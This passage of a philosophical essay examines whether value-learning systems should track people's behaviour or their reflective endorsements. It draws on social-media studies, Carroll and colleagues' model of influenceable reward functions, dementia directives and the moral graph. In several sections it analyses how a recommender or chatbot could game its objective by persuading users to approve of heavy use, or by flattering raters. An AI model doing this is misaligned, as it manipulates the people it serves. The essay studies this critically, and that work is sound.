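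If the model is right, what people do matches what they endorse for more than two thirds of the time they spend on these apps. The endorsement view is right that people would not have chosen the remaining third in advance. That is a serious amount of time, but it is far from enough to show that people's conduct is generally a poor guide to what they want.

The figure does not show that the advance choice is the right one. In the model, a self-control problem means using more than one would have chosen beforehand, so an hour the woman enjoys at midnight counts as a mistake if she would have ruled it out at noon. In a policy brief of June 2026, Allcott and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider ways to help people act on their "long-run preferences". That may be good advice, but it assumes that those preferences should take priority.

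The effects on well-being don't answer the question either. People with the limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than they intended. Their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), an increase that could easily be due to chance. The bonus raised it by 0.09, mostly by improving concentration. If the woman gets her thirty minutes, she may be pleased that she kept to her limit but not noticeably happier.

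### Ranking feeds by what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied what Twitter showed its users. The site's ranking algorithm predicted which tweets a user would reply to, share or linger on. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

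Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but with political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18. If the ratings followed a bell curve and someone drew one tweet at random from each list, the algorithm's tweet would have the higher rating about 52 percent of the time overall, and about 45 percent of the time if both were political.

The first result partly supports the view that engagement measures what people want. The algorithm keeps people on the site for longer, and on average they don't mind what it shows them. But they prefer its choices only very slightly, which seems a small benefit for the extra time they spend. The second result supports distrust of engagement in one important area, politics, because people apparently engage with political anger that they would rather not see. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more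 anger and more hostility to the other political side, and made readers feel worse about that side.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked about twenty tweets per user by what the user had said about them and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

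An endorsement theorist could reply that a quick yes or no to a tweet is not real endorsement. Someone who says yes to a tweet insulting her opponents may still wish she didn't enjoy such things, which the survey did not measure. That seems right, but it means an engineer cannot claim to serve people's reflective values just by adding a survey button to a feed.

The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally liked tweets in favour of those without hostility. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without narrowing the range of opinion. The change is sensible, but it came from the researchers' view of what a feed should do rather than a request from users.

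The simulation has other limits. Nobody used the new feed, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half the tweets in it. With a larger pool of tweets, users might have welcomed civil posts from people they disagreed with. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues against replacing behaviour with stated preferences because people know which plate of nachos they prefer, for example, but often can't explain how they came to prefer it. This recalls choice blindness. The paper recommends combining people's statements with other evidence, such as their searches and reaction times. This is reasonable, but it again raises the problem of how much each kind of evidence should count.

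In newer studies, people judge whole feeds as well as single posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter timeline, one with the site's ranking and one that favoured a value they held, and said which contained more of that value. A ranking must pass this test to count as reflecting someone's values, but people could recognise such a feed without wanting to use it.

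Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. They asked each participant to build a news feed for an invented person, partly to reduce the pressure to look good. These feeds had more reliable sources than one designed for engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. But the study left out people whose statements and behaviour agreed, so it cannot show how common the gap is. Because the participants were choosing for someone else, they may also have picked the news they thought people ought to read, much as Newman's students gave Jim the values they thought he ought to have.

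A much larger experiment let people try the alternative for themselves. Researchers built recommenders that targeted either each person's actual preferences or the preferences that person ideally wanted to have, and tested them on 6,488 people. The recommenders that targeted ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were willing to pay more for them. The willingness to pay is the hardest of these results for Caplan to dismiss, provided that people would actually pay.

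## When a learning system changes what people endorse

A recommender that targets the preferences people would ideally like to have can succeed in two ways. It can bring what people see closer to their ideals, or it can bring their ideals closer to what they see. The woman with the feed approves of thirty minutes an evening and spends two hours. Suppose an engineer tells a machine to shrink the gap between her use $u$ and the use she endorses, $e$. At the start,

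$$|u-e|=|120-30|=90.$$

The machine could close the app after thirty minutes. It could also leave the app open and try to change $e$, for instance by showing her posts by accomplished people who scroll all evening. If she comes to approve of two hours, the gap is zero. She now wants to scroll, is glad that she wants to, and would mind if the desire faded, so she passes the endorsement test.

A learning system can change what people endorse without anyone planning it. The algorithm repeats whatever lowers the gap between a user's habits and her opinion of them, and changing her opinion of a habit may be easier than changing the habit. In choice blindness experiments, people readily defend views they did not hold a few minutes earlier. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions people expressed. Both findings make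 it more plausible that a feed can change which desires someone endorses, though neither shows that it can.

Her later approval doesn't show that the change was good for her, because the system produced the approval too. If the same methods could have made her approve of one hour or four, her approval of two is no evidence that two is right for her. Carlsmith raised this difficulty for ideal reflection with his examples of the novel and the bliss machine, but here the system that judges success also controls what she reads.

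### Judging by old desires or new ones

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) describes an extreme case of this problem, a machine that alters a person's brain so that she desires everything that actually happens. It reverses Nozick's Experience Machine by fitting her desires to the world. If her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, she could hardly do better than enter. Forrester thinks entering would be bad for her because she would lose any motive to change things and become lethargic.

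The desires a person had before a change are a poor standard for judging it, because nearly every change of desire fails by that standard, including most of those that come with growing up. For example, someone who wants coffee every morning is less likely to get it if she stops wanting it, so losing that desire looks like a mistake when judged by the desires she has now.

Judging the change by the new desires is no better. Forrester compares acquiring a desire to go to Mars with acquiring one to take up woodworking. Woodworking seems the better choice because the person is more likely to get what she wants. The same reasoning implies that the best desires to acquire are those the world already satisfies, which are the ones the desire machine supplies. Teaching the woman to approve of the two hours she already spends does the same thing on a small scale.

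One reply is that desires should change only in modest steps that make them more coherent. Forrester objects that an adult's desires are not a coherent extension of the ones she had at five, and that a person with no desires is perfectly coherent. One plausible requirement of coherence is that people should not want things they wish they did not want, which the woman violates every night when she wants to scroll through the feed. Another objection is that persuading her to approve of scrolling would resolve this conflict just as effectively as removing the desire.

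Forrester's own answer is that a desire can fit its object or fail to, just as fear fits only what is dangerous. Satisfying a desire then adds more to a person's well-being when its object is more desirable for her. What is desirable may vary between individuals (it is fitting for Forrester's dog to want dog food), but it does not depend only on what they happen to want. This explains what is wrong with the desire machine, but it is hard to use in value learning. A machine would have to know how desirable two hours of the feed are for this woman, and if it knew that, it would have much less need to find out what she endorses.

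### How an endorsement came about

Other philosophers judge a desire by its history rather than its content. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms because she could not satisfy an earlier preference, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A protective machine could create such a preference as easily as a greedy machine could. If the protective machine shut the feed every night for a year, the woman might stop caring about her cousins' news only because she had given up on seeing it.

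Adapting is not always a defect, though. If a climber injures her leg and comes to love chess, it would be odd to discount her love of chess because it is an adaptation. A theory of tainted endorsement therefore needs a criterion for which processes taint an endorsement.

Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, describes how Christman began with theories like Frankfurt's and added a condition about history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version, which says that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational.

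An engineer could try having the machine log every post it chose in order to raise the woman's tolerance for long evenings. If she would have objected on seeing the log in the first week, her later approval is not autonomous. Her early reaction matters because by the sixth month she might read the same log with gratitude.

The condition is hypothetical, so the verdict could depend on her mood when she imagined reading the log. It also excludes some desires that seem to be a person's own. A pianist may love playing but hate the harsh methods her teacher used to make her practise. She would have resisted those methods if she could, yet her love of playing still seems to be hers.

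Alfred Mele's best-known case on this subject involves two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard and has come to endorse doing so over many years. Beth had wider interests until manipulators secretly gave her Ann's values. Beth is now as wholehearted as Ann, so Frankfurt, who thought the origin of a desire irrelevant, has to treat them alike. Mele treats them differently because the manipulators bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values. In more recent work, he argues that an agent's history also has an important bearing on whether she is morally responsible for what she does.

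A feed rarely bypasses anyone's judgement so completely. The woman reads the posts and thinks about them, and some of their claims may be true. Her case falls between Beth's and that of someone who changes her mind after talking to a friend, as will most real cases of influence by machines, probably.

*Autonomy and History* (2014) explains that most theorists who think a desire's history matters focus on its origins. Mikhail Valdman proposed that what matters is whether the person has since engaged with the desire in the right way. His proposal handles the pianist well. But it would also let Beth's values become her own if she examined them for some years and kept them, even though the manipulators had given her the standards she used.

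Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, starts with people who have been manipulated but still meet all the usual requirements for free action, including higher-order endorsement. He argues that they lack what he calls social autonomy, which also explains what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination. If the wrong is social, it may not settle whether the resulting desire is the person's own. Frankfurt could say that the woman's new love of scrolling is really hers and that the machine wronged her by giving it to her. That position seems reasonable, and it would forbid machines to manufacture endorsement. It gives less guidance on whether a second machine that meets her afterwards should serve her new desire.

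### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. Standard reinforcement learning scores everything with one fixed reward function. Their model has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state and includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$, the model gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person together:

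$$P(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a).$$

The machine's action can therefore change how the person will score its later actions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Suppose the woman has set a timer that closes the feed after thirty minutes, and the machine is planning the next two months. Each month it can respect the timer, which counts as doing nothing, or try to persuade her that long evenings on the feed are fine. One month of persuasion is enough to change her mind. As she is now, she would score a month of respecting the timer at 1 and a month of persuasion at −2. Once persuaded, she would score them at 0 and 5.

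| Whose scores count | Respect the timer for two months | Persuade her for two months |
|---|---|---|
| The woman as she is now | 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| The woman as persuasion would leave her | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| The woman as she is in each month | 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 + 5 = 3 |

The last row is what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. It lets her approval in the second month outweigh her objection in the first, though it sounds fair because it counts each month as she experiences it. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come close to this objective, since every click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

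A machine that planned only one month ahead would leave her alone, because persuasion would lose 2 points and gain nothing. Over a year, persuasion would score 53 and the timer 12. But shorter planning does not remove every bad incentive. Clickbait brings an immediate gain and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans only a short way ahead favours it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

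Real-time reward also adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they shared a scale. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the person scores them at 25 and 20. Over two rounds, leaving the person alone earns 10, while influencing once and then stopping earns 25, so the machine influences the person even though both versions prefer to be left alone. The woman could protect herself by exaggerating, since a score of −4 for persuasion would bring the total in the last row down to 1, but her persuaded self could exaggerate too.

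Using only her final judgement is worse, because it ignores her present objection. Carroll and colleagues see a version of this problem in chatbots trained on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn approval by flattering them or leaving things out.

Relying on her initial judgement protects her in this example, but it can also fail. If a machine began learning only after someone had persuaded her, it would keep her persuaded. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one. He hates being a poet once he becomes one, but an assistant that follows his original ambition keeps encouraging him forever.

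They consider five further objectives. If we apply them to the timer, most leave the woman alone, but each has a cost elsewhere.

| Objective | What the machine counts | Its choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The scores she would have given over time without the machine | Timer | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | Her scores in each month, if her preferences develop as they would have anyway | Timer | May permit almost nothing |
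| Myopic | Her score for the next step only | Timer | Can favour clickbait and is less capable |
| Privileged | The scores of one chosen version of her | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Improvements that no version of her would rate below inaction | Timer | Inaction may be all that is left |

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to allow some influence without deciding which influences are legitimate. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if its expected total reward, $EU$, satisfies

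$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \geq\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}})\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

and the machine then chooses a qualifying policy that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook and the teacher that Taylor might become disagree about which is better, but everyone agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the machine may encourage either.

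This generalises a test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people later judge that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have corrupted that judgement, and suggested requiring people's approval both before and after. The woman's objection beforehand means that this requirement rules out the persuasion, but it would also rule out Huck's becoming an abolitionist, since he too would have objected beforehand.

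### Two cases with the same mathematics

Carroll and colleagues describe two cases with identical rewards and transitions. In the first, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a machine exposes him to them, he will want to see more. In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She does not want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her, even on days when she is tired. In both cases, the reward before the change is 10 for being left alone and −100 for being influenced. Afterwards, it is −100 for being left alone and 100 for being influenced.

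Most people would want the machine to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but any rule that uses only the reward numbers has to treat them the same way. ParetoUD leaves both alone, so Diana stays on the sofa. Maximizing real-time reward over three or more steps leads the machine to influence both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between building a cautious machine that will often do nothing and deciding for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable, at the risk of getting it wrong.

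This is a serious problem for the endorsement view in particular. The model already records who approves of what and when, but those facts are the same for Bob and Diana, so distinguishing them requires something else. Forrester would point to what they end up wanting, since exercise is more desirable than conspiracy theories. Christman's condition concerns the process that changed them. If someone explained to Bob how the material works on people, he would probably resist it, while Diana might hear a full explanation of the nudge and be only mildly annoyed. Both answers require someone to supply further facts, either about what is desirable or about how each person would react.

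A defender of real-time reward could reply that Bob's scores should reflect how bad it is to become a conspiracy theorist. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the scores come from the kind of methods engineers have, which learn from whatever a person reports or does in a given state, and the persuaded woman would report a high score.

### Approval at the end

*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for its caution. Inaction always qualifies, so in practice the rule would often recommend it. The paper accepts that influence is unavoidable and proposes constraints on how a system may change someone. One of them is reflective endorsement, which judges the whole course of events $\tau$ by the person's preferences at the end, $\theta_T$:

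$$D(\tau;\theta_T)\leq\varepsilon.$$

Here $D$ measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back, and $\varepsilon$ is how much of it the designer tolerates. $D$ is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative.

With the scores above, we can measure $D$ as the shortfall from the better of the two plans. If the machine persuades her, she afterward scores the persuasion at 10 and the timer at 0, so the shortfall is zero. If the machine respects the timer, she scores that at 2 and persuasion at −4, and the shortfall is again zero. Both plans pass, however strict the designer is, so the constraint cannot stop a machine from changing her mind. It rules out only failed persuasion. If she sat through two months of it and kept her old opinion, she would score it at −4, which is 6 points short.

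The paper offers this constraint as one of five, and the others sometimes work better. Another bars a system from increasing factual errors that affect what people want. That would rule out posts telling the woman that sleep is unnecessary, but not a one-sided selection of true stories. A third requires coherence between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values, which favours persuasion because it ends her nightly conflict. The system should also preserve her ability to shape her own future when it is uncertain what she wants, which gives it some reason not to settle the question for her.

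The strongest protection is a limit on how far and how fast her preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them. A tight limit would stop the persuasion, but it would also stop a machine from helping Diana, or an addict, whose preferences without help may be the problem. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing course involves addiction or other serious harm. It leaves the baseline and the size of the limit to designers, so they are choosing which changes count as improvements, as Carroll and colleagues said they would have to.

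The baseline is also hard to define for a feed. A machine that follows a timer is plausibly doing nothing, but a feed has to show the woman something, and any selection will affect her somehow.

### How much people change anyway

People's answers also change when nobody is trying to persuade them, so a learning system needs an estimate of how much change to expect. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

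Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. When a case was repeated, they departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the case. Their answers were more consistent on easy cases, where nearly everything favoured one patient.

These rates can make change look more common than it is. Suppose someone gives her less usual answer 20 percent of the time, at random. If a machine asks her the same question on two days, the chance that her answers differ is

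$$2\times 0.8\times 0.2=0.32.$$

A machine that treated every difference as a change of mind would count one in about a third of such pairs, even though nothing about her had changed.

Some of the movement was probably more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed less as the sessions grew further apart. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but people differed a lot. The researchers split participants at the median on how steady their answers were and how steady their models were. Among the 147 people in the steadiest group, decisions became simpler over time and relied more on the factor each person thought most important. The 153 people in the least steady group kept changing how much each factor mattered. When neural networks were trained on individuals, their error rates were about 16 percentage points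 higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest.

Keswani and colleagues ask which of these changes a learner should follow. People whose decisions became simpler may have worked out what matters to them, which would make their later answers better evidence. But their choices would look the same if they had tired after hundreds of comparisons and stopped reading past the first few lines, and then the earlier answers would be better. The study lasted only days and had laypeople make imaginary decisions, so it gives little idea of how much someone's values might change over years of using a personal assistant.

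They recommend asking people for their reasons. That should help distinguish a tired participant from a thoughtful one, because the tired one will have little to say. It would help less with the woman after two months of persuasion, since she would also have learned what to say from the posts that changed her mind.

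## Whose endorsement counts: people who cannot reflect and people who disagree

Asking people for their reasons works only with people who can give them. A baby crying for milk has no opinion about whether she ought to want it. Frankfurt would call her a wanton, as he would any animal. If a machine gave weight only to the desires a person endorses in herself, every weight in the baby's reward function would be zero, and the machine would have no reason to feed her.

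An endorsement theorist can avoid this by counting every desire that the agent has not disowned, much as Hubin lets any desire give a reason unless it conflicts with the agent's values. The baby's desire for milk then counts. But so does a dog's strong desire for chocolate, which could kill the dog, so somebody else has to judge what is good for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two rules that doctors and courts use to make such judgements about people. Under substituted judgement, whoever decides for a patient tries to work out what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, they ask what would be good for her. Only the best-interests standard fits people who have never been able to make such decisions, but it can still take into account what they care about. If a child who cannot understand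 a medical choice loves dancing, it should count for a lot that one of the treatments would let her go on dancing. This can't settle the matter, though, since she might also value something that would ruin everything else she cares about. Infants don't have even the beginnings of a point of view, so others have to rely on general goods such as comfort and health.

### Margo

People who once reflected on their lives and no longer can are a harder case. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's who painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had ever known. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that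 she now needed such treatment. When she could still reflect, she rejected the life she now enjoys.

Dworkin would follow the document. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why anyone should respect choices that are bad for the person who makes them. He rejects the common answer that people usually know their own interests best, because we let people smoke even when they agree that smoking is bad for them. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape a whole life around their own character and convictions. Deciding how that life should end is a central use of the right to autonomy, and someone with serious dementia has lost the capacity that the right protects.

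Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. If an accident deranged the man and he demanded blood, Dworkin would withhold it, since the man would be appalled by the transfusion when he recovered. If the man pleaded for blood while in his right mind, Dworkin would give it to him, even though he would certainly regret it the next day. Because the man would regret the transfusion in both cases, Dworkin concludes that the decision depends on whether the man has the capacity to change his mind.

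The comparison shows that future regret is not enough to justify withholding the blood. It doesn't show that regret is irrelevant once the capacity has gone, because the deranged man will recover and have to live with what his doctors did. To find out whether lost capacity is enough without regret, we would need a patient who will never recover. Margo is such a patient, and the example was supposed to help with her case.

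Dworkin later argued that following the document would also be in Margo's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains his distinction between experiential interests, which are in enjoying things, and critical interests, which are in having what one values become real. A sailor may care about preserving his wooden boat, and it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo likewise still has an interest in not ending her life with dementia, though she has forgotten her wish to avoid it. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* disputes this and separates what is good for a patient from what should be done all things considered, so treatment could be good for her even if respect for her wishes forbade it.

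Rebecca Dresser, Dworkin's best-known critic on this question, argued that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future. The sailor's boat is a good answer to that, but not to two other points of hers that Carter reports: the earlier Margo did not know what living with dementia would be like, and many people take life one day at a time instead of organising it around critical interests. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser 1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard requests to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

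Her point about ignorance is strong if Sobel is right that a desire has more authority when the person understands its object. The earlier Margo rejected a life she could only imagine. But the present Margo no longer understands what the earlier one was afraid of losing, so neither can compare the two lives.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that patients like Margo can still form critical interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Jaworska also wrote, separates holding values from being able to act on them. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's may still be devoted to her family, or believe in helping others, but be too confused to do much about it. On Jaworska's view, her values still have authority, and the people around her should help her carry them out. Carter lists three conditions that distinguish such a value from a mere desire. The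 person thinks she is right to care about the thing, her self-worth is tied up with it, and its importance to her does not depend on what she gets to experience. She can meet all three without being able to plan her life.

Firlik's description does not show whether Margo meets them. She may only enjoy painting, as other people enjoy a warm bath. It would help to know whether she is proud of her pictures, or minds when one goes badly. If she only enjoys it, Jaworska has another reason for keeping her alive. A few years of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story, while survival is vital to the woman living through those years.

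Carter asks instead whether Margo would reject her present contentment if she could reflect on it, and thinks she would not. This means imagining the woman who now has dementia with the ability to reflect. If we imagined the woman who signed the document, we would get the opposite answer. Carter reasonably defends this choice by saying that Margo will never be without dementia again, but the answer still depends mostly on the starting point, as it did with ideal reflection.

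Carter's more useful suggestion is to look at why Margo refused each treatment. If she refused resuscitation only because she didn't want to live with dementia, her happiness now counts against the refusal. But she may also have refused because resuscitation can break a frail person's ribs and seldom works, and nothing about her painting suggests she has changed her mind about that.

### A machine that looks after her

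Suppose a machine is looking after Margo when she catches an infection that a simple treatment would cure, and her doctors ask the machine what she would want.

| View | Advice about the infection | What the machine has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Follow the document | What she decided while she was still competent |
| Dresser | Probably treat her | How much she enjoys and takes part in her life now |
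| Jaworska | Treat her | What she still values, and how to help her act on it |
| Carter | Treat her, but respect refusals whose reasons still hold | Why she refused each treatment, and whether she has shown any change since |

Jaworska's view requires the most of the machine on ordinary days. If Margo values her family but can't manage the telephone, the machine should place the call. There is also a case for letting her make small choices even when they express no values. Seana Shiffrin, another critic of Dworkin, thinks an important part of autonomy is controlling your experience by making your own choices. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends a similar right based on the "sense of liberty" such choices give. The machine should therefore let Margo read her novel in whatever order she likes. Small children, and arguably animals, have the same kind of claim.

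Dworkin thinks a past choice has authority only if the person really made it, with circumstances like the present ones in mind. On his view, Margo's relatives cannot make that choice for her by working out what would best suit her character. A machine that had read forty years of her letters might predict very accurately what she would have signed. For Dworkin, that prediction could be evidence about her interests, but it would not be her decision. A machine would usually have no such decision to follow, since according to Dresser, in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, relatively few patients leave directives, and most of those who do simply name someone else to decide.

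### Ten people and one feed

Margo's earlier and present selves disagree, but they are the same person. When several people share a system, one person's endorsement can override what another wants.

Suppose ten members of a club share a feed, which an engineer can make lively or calm. Seven use it more when it is lively, and three when it is calm. When the engineer asks which feed they would like to be drawn to, six say the calm one and four the lively one. The simplest way to get these totals is as follows.

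| Members | Feed they use more | Feed they endorse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lively | Lively |
| 3 | Lively | Calm |
| 3 | Calm | Calm |

Seven of the ten members choose the lively feed in practice, but six endorse the calm one. The outcome depends on how the engineer interprets the three who choose the lively feed but endorse the calm one, since the other seven have no inner conflict.

A compromise doesn't remove the choice. Let $e$ be the share of each person's vote that goes to the feed she endorses, with the rest going to the feed she uses more. The totals are

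$$\text{calm}=3+3e,\qquad \text{lively}=7-3e,$$

so the calm feed wins only if $e$ is greater than 2/3. With equal weights, the lively feed wins by 5.5 to 4.5. Totals also hide how divided the group is. The same scores could come from a club in which nine members are torn, six of them using the lively feed while endorsing the calm one and three the other way round.

When the woman's endorsement overrides her urge to scroll, she loses something she has disowned. In the club, though, four people who like the lively feed, and are happy to like it, would lose it because three others wish they liked it less. The engineer could give each member a separate feed, which would satisfy the seven undivided members and leave only the three divided ones to consider. But a club may want a common feed to give its members something to talk about, and a public chatbot needs a default way of answering.

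Neither test treats everyone equally. Learning from conduct favours the heaviest users, because they produce the most data. Asking for endorsement favours people who have time to answer and can explain themselves well, and it would give Margo and the baby no say. If two of the four who endorse the lively feed work nights and never finish the interview, the vote becomes 6 to 2. Another of the four might value the feed because her friends joke together there, but say only that it's fun, which an interviewer could easily mistake for an impulse.

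Being articulate also doesn't guarantee being right. In Huck's Missouri, many people could have explained fluently why he ought to return Jim to his owner. An interviewer looking for considered values would have found many such explanations to record, and might never have thought to ask Jim.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to combine people's values without just counting votes. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, when someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, her wish for a place where they can talk intimately reflects a value, while her need for the restaurant to be open is merely instrumental.

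A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should answer one of three requests. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone who wanted a description of the weapons the January 6th rioters used. Many participants began with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asked about a time they had lived by it, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to when choosing. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which participants could edit.

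GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers define a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Participants thought a parent became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, as both aim at a sense of achievement. They saw no gain in wisdom between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which are different goods.

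The researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one where most participants agreed that the move was a gain. They call the resulting network a moral graph. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by passing support along links. If some people think $A$ is wiser than $B$, and others think $D$ is wiser than $A$, the support for $A$ also helps $D$. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and following the recommendations from person to person.

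They tried this with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97 percent of participants arrived at a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgements. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value's final position was fair. People who began with slogans felt no less well represented than the rest. Participants also rated the process more highly than comparable samples rated a method in which people vote on short statements.

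In the club, this process could favour the calm feed even if only three members started with the values behind it, as long as most of the others thought that coming to share those values would make someone wiser. It could equally favour the lively feed. Either way, it would count opinions about which change makes someone wiser, rather than about which feed is better.

The results are impressive for such divisive questions, but Klingefjord and colleagues take the 89 percent who called their value's position fair as evidence that people endorse the winning value over their own. People who lose an election often say it was fair without necessarily thinking the winner was the better candidate.

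A further doubt comes from one of the published interviews, in which a woman who began by calling abortion murder eventually received a card about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. She objected that this could include Muslims and Buddhists, whose religions she considers false. The chatbot replied that the card was about its interactions with her and would not guide its behaviour towards everyone. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". Yet her card went into a graph meant to shape how a model answers the public. The card also left out her refusal to help other faiths, which may be a bad principle but was one she held.

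### Thick models of value

All three researchers later helped lead a much larger group with broader aims. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is not enough for an AI system to do what its operator intends, because the operator may be serving the wrong goals. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures engagement, the company reports daily active users and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step loses more of what the user cared about. The group wants to align institutions and AI systems together, and thinks this requires better ways of representing values.

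They propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value but leave people free to decide which values to hold. They compare this to a grammar, which determines how to form sentences but not what to say. A model might accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, require a connection to real situations in which people have relied on the value, or check whether the value remains useful from many points of view. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one in a way that people can explain. The moral graph is their main example.

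A preference ordering leaves out the reasons behind a choice, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already argued. Adding preferences about preferences helps less than it seems to, because the designer still has to say which conditions make a preference trustworthy. Edelman and colleagues also criticise giving a model principles in plain text, such as "be helpful", without explaining how the principles relate to one another. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the material would each be helpful in some sense.

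For the club, a thick model would record why each member likes a feed. The woman who said it was fun might value joking with her friends, and a calm feed that kept the jokes might suit nearly everyone. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because it could end some disagreements, whereas a vote would only decide which side wins. But the group says the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It also lists as an open problem how to distinguish an assistant that helps people think about their values from one that subtly manipulates them.

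A thick model could also be wrong about what Margo values. It would miss what she still cares about if it included only criteria that she can explain. Including whatever she attends to with obvious devotion could capture her painting, but the interviews that produced the moral graph would not work with her.

### From wisdom to authority

If most people judge one value wiser than another, that is some evidence in its favour, though how good the evidence is depends partly on the stories they were shown. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Hall and colleagues found that many people will defend a moral opinion they never gave. A good check would be to show some participants a story about the reverse change, in which a parent who had relied on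 curiosity discovers the importance of discipline, and see how many also judge that change a gain in wisdom.

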